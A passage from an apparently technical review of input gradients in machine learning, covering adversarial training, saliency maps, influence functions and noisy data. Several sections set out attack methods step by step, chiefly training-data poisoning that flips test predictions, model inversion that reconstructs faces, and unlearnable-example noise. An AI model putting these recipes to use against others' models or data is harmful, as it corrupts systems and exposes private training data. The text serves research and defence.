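(1 − λ/φ) × (gradient at the original input) + (λ/φ) × (gradient at the perturbed input).

With λ = φ/2, this is training on an equal mix of original and attacked examples, and with λ = φ, it is training on attacked examples only. Ororbia and colleagues conclude that several adversarial training methods all minimise a gradient penalty, although their inventors had presented them as approximations to something else.

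DataGrad was tested on handwritten digits with a small network. A one-step attack with a budget of 0.1 raised the error of an unprotected network from 4.87% to 90.85%. An ordinary penalty on the weights reduced the error under attack only to 89.73%, while DataGrad reduced it to 43.30%. DataGrad also lowered the error on unmodified digits to 3.72%. Robustness therefore need not reduce accuracy on an easy task, although an error of 43% under attack is still high and stronger attacks would probably raise it.

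### Weak features and the cost in accuracy

*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) considers a single-layer classifier with labels y of +1 or −1 and a loss that depends on the score y(w·x). The worst-case perturbation within a max-norm budget of ε lowers this score by exactly ε‖w‖₁.

They then ask how one training step changes each weight on average. Let aᵢ be the average of y·xᵢ, which measures how strongly input i goes with the label. If the inputs are independent within each class, the expected growth of a nonzero weight is at most proportional to

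aᵢ·sign(wᵢ) − ε.

Adversarial training shrinks a weight whenever its input's strength is below the perturbation budget ε. With ε = 0.1, it shrinks the weight of an input with strength 0.05 but can still enlarge the weight of an input with strength 0.3. Few weights remain far from zero, so integrated gradients gives most inputs a score near zero.

The same formula suggests why accuracy can fall. Suppose that each of 1,000 inputs equals 0.05y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. One such input is almost useless, but the sign of their sum matches the label 94% of the time. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can turn every 0.05y into −0.05y, which makes the sum wrong 94% of the time. If one further input is always +1 or −1 and matches the label 85% of the time, the attacker can't reverse its sign. A robust classifier must then rely on that input, which gives 85% accuracy on unmodified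 data, although the weak inputs alone would give 94%.

How much accuracy a model loses depends on the data and the perturbation budget. Chalasani and colleagues found budgets that made attributions much sparser with little or no loss of accuracy on images of digits and clothing and on two tabular datasets. The loss is usually larger on photographs.

### Gradients that resemble the object

In an ordinary image classifier, the plain gradient looks like noise. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks show the structures of the image, and called this an unexpected benefit of robustness. Later papers call such gradients perceptually aligned. Following the gradient over a long distance to raise the score of a chosen class produces a grainy version of the original picture in an ordinary network,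 but features of the chosen class in an adversarially trained one.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect in classifiers made robust by randomised smoothing instead of adversarial training. Randomised smoothing combines a classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of an input. The result suggests that robustness itself causes the effect, rather than a particular training procedure.

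Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offer a geometric explanation. For a linear classifier that decides by the sign of w·x, the distance from an input to the decision boundary is

|w·x|/‖w‖ = ‖x‖·|cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between the input and the weights. The weights are also the input gradient. The length of x is fixed, so the only way to move the boundary further away is to make the gradient point more nearly along the input or directly against it. For the input (3, 4), the weights (1, 0) give a distance of 3 and the weights (4, 3) give 4.8. The maximum, 5, requires weights proportional to the input itself.

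A network with ReLU units almost satisfies the same rule. Each logit equals the sum of its gradient-times-input scores plus a term from the network's constants, known as biases. Let g be the gradient of the difference between the top two logits, and β the difference between their bias terms. The distance to the boundary, estimated from the first-order expansion, is then at most

|x·g|/‖g‖ + |β|/‖g‖.

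The first term is the alignment between the image and the gradient. If the second term is small, a network's decision boundary can be far from the image only if the gradient aligns with the image.

Etmann and colleagues tested this on networks trained with double backpropagation at various strengths. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary. On digits, it rose and then levelled off at about the point where the bias terms became important.

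The explanation holds less well for individual images. On digits, images further from the boundary had better-aligned gradients, but on ImageNet there was no visible correlation between distance and alignment. The median of the signed value x·g/‖g‖ was also close to zero on ImageNet, so the gradient pointed against the image about as often as along it. Alignment rose there because the values became larger in both directions. Like gradient times input, alignment depends on how the pixel values are encoded.

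### Off-manifold robustness

A second explanation uses the division of the gradient into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, add random noise u to an input and compare the effect of its off-manifold part with the effect of the whole. A model is off-manifold robust to degree ρ if

average of (f(x + u⊥) − f(x))² ≤ ρ × average of (f(x + u) − f(x))².

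They prove that, for very small normal noise, this is equivalent to ‖g⊥‖² ≤ ρ‖g‖². To first order, noise u changes the output by g·u, and the average square of this change is the noise variance times ‖g‖². Replacing u with its off-manifold part replaces g with g⊥. In the running example, the ratio ‖g⊥‖²/‖g‖² is 0.25/5.25, or about 0.05, for the weights (2, −1, 0.5) and 9/14, or about 0.64, for the weights (2, −1, −3).

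The theorem relates two ways of measuring the same sensitivity, so it does not explain why training for robustness should lower the ratio. Adversarial training and gradient penalties treat all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the rest of the objective causes on-manifold and off-manifold gradients to change differently. The squared penalty splits into an on-manifold part, λ‖g∥‖², and an off-manifold part, λ‖g⊥‖². Reducing the on-manifold part makes it harder to fit the labels, but training can reduce the off-manifold part without worsening the fit, as with the third weight in the example. They acknowledge having no rigorous proof for deep networks.

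A picture of a dog also varies in ways that have nothing to do with its class, such as the background. In the simplest case, the object s and the background b are independent, and the background is equally likely in every class:

p(x | y) = p(s | y)p(b).

The factor p(b) cancels when Bayes' rule turns these densities into class probabilities, so the best possible classifier has zero gradient with respect to the background. Srinivas and colleagues prove a more general version of this result and call the remaining, informative directions the signal manifold. They expect gradients that lie on this manifold to look meaningful. The distinction between signal and background disappears when the background helps to identify the class, as it often does in datasets with many varied classes.

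To test the account, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with three robustness methods at many strengths. An autoencoder estimated the manifold, and a diffusion model supplied the density gradient for each image's class. They then used a standard measure of visual similarity to compare this density gradient with the classifier's gradient. As the strength increased, the networks passed through three stages:

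| Strength of robust training | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Similarity to the density gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Above on-manifold | Roughly unchanged | High | Low |
| Intermediate | Below on-manifold | Roughly unchanged | Still high | Highest |
| Excessive | Low | Falling | Falls steeply | Falling |

All three methods gave this pattern, which supports the argument about the two parts of the penalty. The pattern also suggests a second way that strong training lowers accuracy, by eventually suppressing sensitivity to changes that distinguish the classes. The similarity measure is less conclusive because the experiment used only the density gradient for one class, while the best classifier's gradient depends on the difference between that gradient and the density gradient for all the data.

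In another test, the researchers placed a letter A beside each handwritten digit as a distraction. Both networks reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, but the difference was much larger in the adversarially trained network. This agrees with the DiffROAR results, in which large gradients marked useful pixels far more reliably in adversarially trained networks.

Robust training can make faulty data harder to find and correct. As it shrinks the third weight toward zero, the loss on the faulty record (1, 1, 2) also approaches zero, so a search for large errors would miss the fault.

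### Training for aligned gradients

If robust networks have aligned gradients, training a network to have aligned gradients might make it robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by training networks without any perturbed images. They added a second loss term that compares the direction of each logit's gradient with a target direction. The term ignores the gradient's length, so it does not penalize large gradients.

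They tried several targets. The simplest picks one arbitrary training image r for each class and points from the current image x toward it, so the target is r − x. The most principled uses a diffusion model and subtracts the density gradient for all images from the density gradient for the class, which gives the direction in which that class's probability rises fastest. The following results are for a small residual network on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack:

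| Training | Unmodified images | Euclidean budget 0.5 | Max-norm budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients toward one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, max norm | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Aligning the gradients made the models robust, and giving the alignment term more weight made them more so. AutoAttack includes a search that doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the robustness. Accuracy fell by about 15 points, compared with 7 to 11 for adversarial training.

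The method outperformed adversarial training in two settings where adversarial training does badly. On a dataset with only 5,000 training images, it reached 74.79% accuracy without an attack and 65.96% under the Euclidean attack, compared with 54.99% and 46.04% for Euclidean adversarial training. It also did better on a transformer trained from scratch. Adding the alignment term to adversarial training improved robustness by 0.9 to 5.3 points.

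It is less clear whether the gradients have to look meaningful. Targets that point every image toward one arbitrary picture of a cat capture only crudely what makes an image more cat-like, yet they accounted for most of the Euclidean robustness. If the logit gradients matched these targets in length as well as direction, the gradient of the difference between two logits would be r₁ − r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the two classes' chosen images. This gradient is the same for every input, as in a linear model. Part of the benefit may therefore come from gradients that vary smoothly and consistently, whatever they look like. Ganz and colleagues do not separate this effect from the effect of gradients that look meaningful.

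### Clear maps and faithful maps

Replacing a network with an adversarially trained one changes which model is being explained. The ordinary network's speckled saliency map may accurately show what that network responds to, and the robust network's clear map is not evidence about the ordinary network's decisions. Whether the clear map describes the robust network well is a narrower question.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured four properties separately:

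- Sparsity is high when a few pixels receive most of the score.
- Input stability is the similarity of the maps before and after adding random noise that does not change the prediction.
- Output stability compares the change in the map with the change in the logits.
- Faithfulness is measured by removing the highest-scoring pixels first and seeing how quickly accuracy falls.

They compared an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with feature-map smoothing. The smoothing step blurs the network's internal features after an early layer, then adds a learned mixture of the blurred features back to the originals. It should reduce sudden changes in the gradient, since for a single-layer model the change in the gradient is limited by the model's curvature. These are the results for plain gradients on CIFAR-10:

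| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Sparsity (higher is sparser) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Output instability (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Adversarial training made the maps much sparser and more stable under input noise, but output stability worsened on all three datasets. Smoothing recovered part of this loss, more on pictures of clothing than on CIFAR-10. The output stability measure may exaggerate the loss because it divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. An adversarially trained network's logits tend to change less, so the ratio can rise even if the map changes no more than before.

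Adversarial training hardly changed faithfulness. The plain gradient's score rose from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, fell from 0.22 to 0.21 on clothing and stayed at 0.13 on a ten-class version of ImageNet. Integrated gradients improved more on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by 0.07 each. Comparisons between networks are uncertain because some may handle missing pixels worse than others.

Adversarial training increased people's trust in the model much more than it improved the faithfulness of the gradient maps. Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision 60 pairs of images and plain gradient maps, from CIFAR-10 and the clothing data. On a five-point scale, average agreement with "I trust the model's classification" rose from 2.02 for the ordinary network to 3.08 for the adversarially trained one and 3.14 with smoothing. Yet the adversarially trained networks made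 about twice as many mistakes as the ordinary ones on both datasets. The students saw no accuracy figures, so they were responding to how the maps looked.

### How much of the input space a class fills

These studies measured gradients at or near real images. Salvatore and colleagues instead started from random noise, and their measurements of confidently classified inputs test how far the improvement extends. They calculated the dimension of such a set from the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along its principal directions:

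(Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ².

The measure equals k if the variance is spread equally over k directions and is zero elsewhere. It fell from about 3,060 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to about 250 for the most robust ones, which is still 25 times the figure for real photographs.

Moderate robustness was not enough to make the generated images recognisable. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced noise for every class, with dimensions from 1,397 to 3,016. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, with dimensions of 140, 133 and 80 for these classes. A network can therefore have aligned gradients around photographs and still give confident but meaningless answers for other inputs.

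Training on far more data did not remove the problem either. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, accepted images that varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom". The images it accepted as matching a string of random letters varied in about as many dimensions.

### Reconstructing private training data

Gradients that contain recognisable features may also help an attacker recover a model's training data. In a model inversion attack on a face classifier, the attacker picks a person the classifier can identify and searches for an image that it assigns to that person. The search uses gradient descent on the loss, but it is restricted to images from a generator that produces only faces. The attacker can therefore use only the part of the gradient that corresponds to changes in a face, and this part may make up more of the gradient in a robust network.

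Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, examined this for 13 kinds of training. Researchers usually score such attacks with a separate face classifier, called the evaluator, which tries to identify the person in each reconstruction. Smith and colleagues scored the same images again with an adversarially trained evaluator. A third measure is the distance between each reconstruction and real photographs of the person, according to a face-recognition network. These are results for one network design, under the standard attack:

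| Training of the attacked network | Test accuracy | Identified by ordinary evaluator | Identified by robust evaluator | Distance from real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
| Adversarial, smaller budget | 92.8% | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| Adversarial, larger budget | 89.1% | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |
| Deliberately made less robust | 94.1% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.225 |

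Adversarial training appears to protect privacy when reconstructions are scored with the ordinary evaluator, but to weaken it when they are scored with the robust one. Smith and colleagues do not treat either result as correct, because each evaluator may be biased towards reconstructions built from the kind of features it uses. The distance measure is also inconclusive. Reconstructions from one adversarially trained network were slightly closer to the real faces than those from the ordinary network, and reconstructions from the other were slightly further away. With stronger attacks, the ordinary network's reconstructions were closer than those from either adversarially trained network.

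The last row is better evidence for a link because all three measures agree. Deliberately making a network less robust greatly reduced what the attack recovered and barely lowered accuracy. Robustness also predicted leakage for types of training that the researchers had left out when fitting their statistical model. The prediction scored 0.60 with the standard attack and evaluator, and 0.74 with stronger attacks and the robust evaluator, where 1 is a perfect fit.

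The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker. A direct measure of how well the gradient aligned with the generator's faces predicted leakage poorly, scoring only 0.09 on the same left-out types. Smith and colleagues suggest this is because alignment, unlike robustness, depends on the path of a particular attack. They leave open whether a practical defence can prevent reconstruction without making the model easier to fool.

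## Changing training inputs: the gradient through learning

Adversarial training changes a model by changing its training inputs. The input gradient can't measure this effect because it holds the weights fixed, so it only shows how a finished model would respond to a different input. Measuring the effect requires another gradient, which gives how changing a training input changes the learned weights and, through them, the loss on some other input.

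The loss gradient at a training input can be zero even when the gradient through learning is not. Suppose the model f(x) = wx learns from two records, an input of 1 with target 2 and an input of 2 with target 4. The best weight is 2, which fits both records exactly, so the loss gradient at each input is zero. But if the second input were 2.1, the best weight would be 1.92, and the prediction for a new input of 3 would fall from 6 to 5.77.

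### Deriving the second gradient

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, derive this gradient with influence functions, a statistical technique for estimating how a fitted model depends on each record. Let w be the weights that minimise the average loss over n records. At this minimum, the weight gradient of the average loss is zero. The derivation then takes these steps:

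1. Change one training input from x to x + δ. The weight gradient of that record's loss changes by about Mδ. The matrix M contains the mixed derivatives, which give the rate at which each entry of the weight gradient changes with each input value.
2. The weight gradient of the average loss is now Mδ/n instead of zero, so the old weights are no longer the best ones.
3. Moving the weights by Δw changes this gradient by about HΔw. Here H is the Hessian of the average loss with respect to the weights, not the inputs as in the earlier attacks on explanations.
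4. At the new minimum the two changes cancel, so Δw = −H⁻¹Mδ/n.
5. Multiplying Δw by the weight gradient of the loss on a test input gives the change in that loss:

change in test loss ≈ −(1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹Mδ.

The factors in front of δ form the gradient of the test loss with respect to the training input. In the example, M is 4 and H is 2.5, so raising the second input by 0.1 should change the weight by −4 × 0.1/(2 × 2.5) = −0.08. The true change is −0.078.

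The Hessian measures how steeply the average loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. If the loss rises steeply when a weight moves, a change to one record can shift that weight only slightly. In the example, adding a third record with input 10 and target 20 reduces the shift from −0.08 to −0.004.

The same method estimates that removing a record moves the weights by H⁻¹∇L/n, where ∇L is the gradient of that record's loss with respect to the weights. This gradient is zero for the second record, so removing that record would leave the model unchanged, although an error in its input would change the model.

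A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid computing the full matrix by using Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as long to compute as a gradient. They solve for H⁻¹∇L(test) once per test input and reuse the result for every training record.

### Altering a training image to change a test prediction

Koh and Liang used this gradient to attack a classifier that distinguishes dogs from fish. They trained only the last layer of an Inception network, using 1,800 images. To make the model misclassify a chosen test image, they applied PGD to a training image, repeatedly moving its pixels by the sign of the gradient and retraining the model.

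The model originally classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of these images, Koh and Liang ran a separate attack:

| Training images altered | Test images that the attack flipped |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 10 | All but one of 591 |

The changes were so small that each altered image kept its original 8-bit pixel values. Saving it as an 8-bit file would erase the attack, so the attacker needs a way to supply more precise values. But the changes were large inside the network, where they moved the image's features about as far as the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. Ambiguous images were especially effective. Koh and Liang flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 photographs of a particular dog by altering one picture that contained both a dog and a fish.

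This was a favourable case for influence functions because training only the last layer amounts to logistic regression, for which the loss has a single minimum and the approximation works well. The attack is mathematically equivalent to one that Biggio and colleagues developed in 2012 for a simpler classifier, though theirs needed visible changes to the images.

### Finding mislabelled records

Influence can also help people decide which records to check. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails and trained a spam filter on the result. They then ranked the emails by self-influence, an estimate of how much the loss on an email would rise if the model trained without it. Checking emails in this order repaired the data faster than checking the highest-loss emails first or checking at random.

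For the one-weight model, self-influence is proportional to the squared error times the squared input, so both large errors and unusual inputs raise a record's score. A rare but correct record can therefore score highly, and a person still has to decide whether the label is wrong.

In another test, Koh and Liang removed most of the children from a hospital dataset, leaving four, three of whom had returned to hospital within 30 days. The model then misclassified many other children. For one of these mistakes, each of the four remaining children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential record. The gradient with respect to their inputs also showed that the column marking a patient as a child contributed strongly. The model's weights were much less informative, since 14 of the 127 columns had larger weights than the child column. Correcting individual values would not fix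 this problem, because it came from the selection of patients, and all four records could have been accurate.

### Reliability in deep networks

The usual formula is often inaccurate for deep networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared the formula's estimates with the results of retraining. For a small network that classified flowers, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also made the estimates worse.

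One cause is the kind of arbitrary weight described earlier. Changing such a weight doesn't change the average loss, so the Hessian is zero in that direction and has no inverse. Researchers usually fix this by adding a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal, which is called damping. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains that the result then instead approximates how the model would respond if it also had to stay close to its current weights and outputs.

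In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoid the Hessian by treating the whole training run as one long calculation and applying the chain rule backwards through every weight update. They removed random 1% samples of the training data and compared the predicted losses with the losses measured after retraining. The rank correlation was 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. It was 0.97 for fine-tuning a language model with two billion weights.

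The predictions are this accurate only if the retrained model starts from the same initial weights and is trained on the data in the same order, and if the outcome of training changes smoothly with the data. They also become less accurate as more data are removed. Each test input requires a separate calculation that takes three to five times as long as training.

The same technique can produce much stronger attacks on training data. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) changed a small fraction of the CIFAR-10 training set by following the gradient through learning. This lowered accuracy on new images from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%. With standard training procedures, the gradients were often infinite or unhelpful, so they first adjusted the network to make training smoother.

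The method remains difficult to apply to longer training runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied it to small language models learning arithmetic from scratch. In a run of 30,518 steps, the gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5% at each step as the calculation moved backwards. Even the lower rate would multiply the gradient by more than 10⁵² over the full run, beyond the range of 32-bit numbers, and 44.7% of the scores were not finite. Limiting the gradient's size produced finite scores, but their correlation with the results of retraining was about 0.2. Over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.99.

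Even accurate scores may apply to only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the correlation between rankings of the same blocks of text was at most 0.09. Broader patterns were more stable, with worked examples and basic arithmetic facts containing more than their share of both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

A high influence score also doesn't show why a record matters. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models with and without sentences containing a particular fact or grammatical construction, then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or construction.

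Influence estimates are useful for studying a known training run or choosing records to inspect, but they are weak evidence that a particular record would help or harm another model.

### Adding the loss gradient to stored inputs

A simpler approach changes the training inputs with the ordinary input gradient as the model learns. Mosca and Magoulas (2018), in *Hardening against adversarial examples with the Smooth Gradient Method*, add a multiple of the loss gradient to each stored image after every pass through the data:

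x ← x + λ∇L.

With a positive λ, the change raises the loss, so the method resembles adversarial training more than data correction. Unlike the fast gradient sign method, it uses the gradient's actual size, so the changes are small once the network fits an image well. The changes also accumulate, whereas Nøkland (2015), in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, computes a new sign step from the original image each time and discards it after one weight update.

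Mosca and Magoulas used λ = 0.2 and found no significant change in accuracy on unmodified images. These are their results under a sign attack with a step of 0.1:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | With stored changes | Ordinary training with augmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.20% | 66.86% | 74.24% | 74.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.19% | 40.92% | 48.47% | 48.29% |

Augmentation (randomly rotating, enlarging and mirroring the training images) improved robustness more than the gradient updates did, and combining the two brought no further benefit. Mosca and Magoulas report that values of λ between −1 and 1 worked well. A negative value lowers the loss, so the direction of the gradient may not have mattered much. They tested only a one-step attack, so their results can't rule out gradient masking.

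### Unlearnable examples

Lowering the loss can do far more damage to training data than raising it. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, wanted to let people publish photographs that others could not use to train a classifier. They add faint noise that minimises the training loss:

minimise over the weights: the average over the data of min L(x + d, y), where ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

Adversarial training has a maximum in place of the inner minimum. For CIFAR-10, with a max-norm budget of 8/255, the method works as follows:

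1. Train a network for ten weight updates on the images with their current noise.
2. Change the noise on every image with 20 steps of PGD, moving against the sign of the loss gradient.
3. Repeat until the network misclassifies fewer than 1% of the altered images.
4. Publish the altered images and discard the network.

A second version uses one noise pattern for all the images in a class. Huang and colleagues trained new networks on the altered images and tested them on clean ones. These are the results for a ResNet-18, with the accuracy after training on clean images given first:

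| Dataset | Separate noise for each image | One pattern per class |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 96.02% → 8.22% | 95.98% → 9.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.77% → 19.93% | 94.95% → 16.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.96% → 14.81% | 70.50% → 3.95% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 60.42% → 12.20% | 76.52% → 2.70% |

The noise also worked against network designs other than the one used to create it.

With one noise pattern per class, the pattern identifies the label perfectly. It is faint at each pixel, but a network can add up its effect over thousands of pixels, as in the sign attack. The network can therefore fit the training labels without learning what the objects look like, which doesn't help it classify clean test images, since they don't contain the pattern. Huang and colleagues also added one class's noise to clean test images of other classes. When at least 80% of the training images had carried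 such noise, the network assigned about three quarters or more of these test images to the noise's class.

The explanation is less certain when each image has its own noise. Huang and colleagues argue that the loss on such images is already so low that the network has nothing left to learn. But a new network starts with random weights and a high loss, so it must learn something from the altered images that doesn't carry over to clean ones.

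Whether images in a class share the same noise can matter more than whether the noise raises or lowers the loss. Random noise and noise that raised the loss did not prevent learning when they differed from image to image, but they did when every image in a class had the same noise. Stopping training early recovered much of the accuracy in those cases, but did not help against noise that lowered the loss.

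The effect also depends on how much of the data carries the noise. With noise on 80% of the CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was about 87%, compared with 84.30% for a network trained only on the clean 20%. The altered images contributed little, but they did not stop the network from learning from the clean ones. In a face-recognition test, 50 of 10,575 people had altered photographs. The network recognised clean photographs of these people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. It could still determine fairly well whether two photographs showed the same person, because it had learned general facial features from the other people.

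### Adversarial training and other defences

Someone who wants to train on protected images can try to weaken the noise. When each image had its own noise, mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 19.93% to 58.51%. When all images in a class shared one noise pattern, accuracy with mixup was only 17.63%.

Adversarial training was much more effective, reaching 85% accuracy. Huang and colleagues compare this with 94.95% for ordinary training on clean images, but adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean data too. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks described earlier reached about 82% to 87% on unmodified images, so adversarial training had removed most of the protection.

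The analysis of weak features in the previous section suggests why. Noise of at most 8/255 can't by itself create a link to the label that a perturbation of 8/255 couldn't cancel, so adversarial training with that budget discourages the network from using the link. When Huang and colleagues increased the noise to 24/255 but kept the training budget at 8/255, accuracy fell to 79%. Noise of that size is also easier to see.

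*Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) argues that people can still exploit the protected data. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) lists attempts to make the noise withstand augmentation, attempts to detect and corrupt it, and versions for text, music and medical images.

### When lowering the loss repairs data

Unlearnable examples and data correction both change inputs to lower the loss. They differ mainly in these respects:

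| | Clearning | DenoGrad | Unlearnable examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the changes | Penalty on their squared size | Error threshold and maximum number of passes | Maximum change per pixel |
| Model while the inputs change | Learns at the same time | Fixed | Learns in short bursts |
| Model that uses the result | The same model | New, simpler models | New models |
| Main test | New, uncorrected data | Corrected data | Clean images |

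Huang and colleagues also tried replacing the fixed limit with a penalty on the squared size of the noise, which gives the same kind of objective as Clearning, with a classification loss. The resulting images were almost as hard to learn from, so the form of the limit is not what makes the noise harmful.

How the weights and inputs change together may matter more. In Clearning, both change at every step, whereas Huang and colleagues limit the number of weight updates between changes to the noise. The noise can then make the labels easy to predict before the network has learned much from the images. DenoGrad prevents this by holding the model fixed, but its changes to the inputs still depend on the targets.

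A correction can also create a shared pattern. The two houses had identical records, but the correction moved them in opposite directions because their prices differed. A new model can learn to predict prices from such changes, just as an image classifier learns the noise shared by a class's images. If the recorded inputs were wrong, the same changes may also make them more accurate.

AdCorDA changed images to fit their labels without serious harm. It altered fewer than 6% of the training images, then trained the network further on the originals. Huang and colleagues likewise found that noise on 20% of the images lowered accuracy only from 94.95% to about 94.3%.

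Whether researchers would notice the damage depends on the test data. The network that produced the CIFAR-10 noise misclassified fewer than 1% of the altered images, so a test on those images would make the changes look successful. A new network trained on the altered images scored only 19.93% on clean images. When no clean records exist, researchers can avoid the leakage described earlier by testing on uncorrected records.

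## What noisy data do to the gradient

Unlike the deliberate noise in unlearnable examples, the errors in ordinary data are accidental. Sensors fluctuate, people assign wrong labels, and a whole dataset may pass through the same faulty process. Random errors in the inputs tend to make a model's gradient too small, while random errors in the targets can make it too large. A bias shared by the whole dataset can make the model depend on the wrong feature.

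### Random input noise as a smoothness penalty

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what happens when a training program adds new random noise to the inputs each time it uses a record. Let the noise u be independent in each input, with mean 0 and variance η². If g is the gradient of the output and H is its matrix of second derivatives, then

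f(x + u) ≈ f(x) + g·u + ½uᵀHu.

Substituting this into half the squared error and averaging over the noise gives

average loss ≈ ½(f(x) − y)² + ½η²‖g‖² + ½η²(f(x) − y)·tr H,

where tr H is the sum of the second derivatives ∂²f/∂xᵢ².

The last term can be negative, which would make it a poor training objective. Bishop shows that it vanishes at the minimum, apart from terms of order η⁴. A flexible model trained on many records outputs nearly the average target for each input, so positive and negative errors cancel even if individual errors are not small. The remaining term penalises the squared length of the output gradient, so noisy training favours smooth functions. The result requires small noise and a large dataset.

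Bishop derives a similar penalty for a classifier that outputs one probability p. In terms of the logit's gradient g, it is ½η²p(1 − p)‖g‖². The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99, so the noise mainly smooths the function near the decision boundary. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026) carries out the same expansion for networks with many logits.

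Random noise gives a much weaker penalty than an attack of the same length. For a linear model that fits its target exactly, a Euclidean attack with budget ε raises the loss by ½ε²‖w‖², and random noise with variance η² per input raises it by ½η²‖w‖² on average. Noise of typical length ε has η² = ε²/n, where n is the number of inputs, so its penalty is 1/n as large. This is consistent with the earlier result that training on random noise did little to protect digit classifiers.

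Noise in every direction also shrinks weights that ordinary training leaves at their random initial values, such as the weight of x₃ when every real record has x₃ = 0. In *Staying on the Manifold*, Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) instead project the noise onto the tangent space and show that it then penalises only the on-manifold part of the gradient. Noise that follows the manifold improved predictions on strongly curved surfaces in three dimensions. However, it would leave the weight of x₃ arbitrary, so it may not improve saliency maps or resistance to attacks even when it improves accuracy.

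### Badly measured inputs have smaller coefficients

Measurement noise has the same effect as noise added in training. Each record contains only one random error, but in a large dataset, averaging over records takes the place of averaging over repeated errors on the same record.

Suppose that the target is y = bz, where the true value z has mean 0 and variance τ², and that the recorded value x contains independent noise with variance σ². A linear model with weight w has the average loss

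½(b − w)²τ² + ½σ²w².

The second term is Bishop's penalty. The loss is smallest at

w = b·τ²/(τ² + σ²).

If the noise has the same variance as the true values, the coefficient halves. Collecting more records does not help, because the formula already assumes an unlimited number. Martin and Elster note that standard fitting methods are also biased for nonlinear models with noisy inputs. *Diffusion Removes Langevin's Conditioning Dependence* (2026) finds the same kind of shrinkage when a linear model learns a density gradient from noisy data.

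In the earlier denoising example, this fraction was 0.8 and the best estimate of the true value z was 0.8x, so the best prediction of bz is 0.8bx. The model's weight is therefore 0.8b, which is the true effect b multiplied by the best denoising factor, 0.8.

A saliency map understates the importance of a badly measured variable. Suppose the target equals 2z₁ − z₂ + 0.5z₃, where the true inputs z are uncorrelated with variance 1. If only the measurement x₁ is noisy, with a noise variance of 4, its weight in a fitted linear model falls from 2 to 0.4. The map then ranks x₁ last, although z₁ has the largest effect on the target. The map describes the model correctly, and the small weight gives the best linear predictions from these noisy records. With a better sensor, however, the same model would respond too weakly to x₁.

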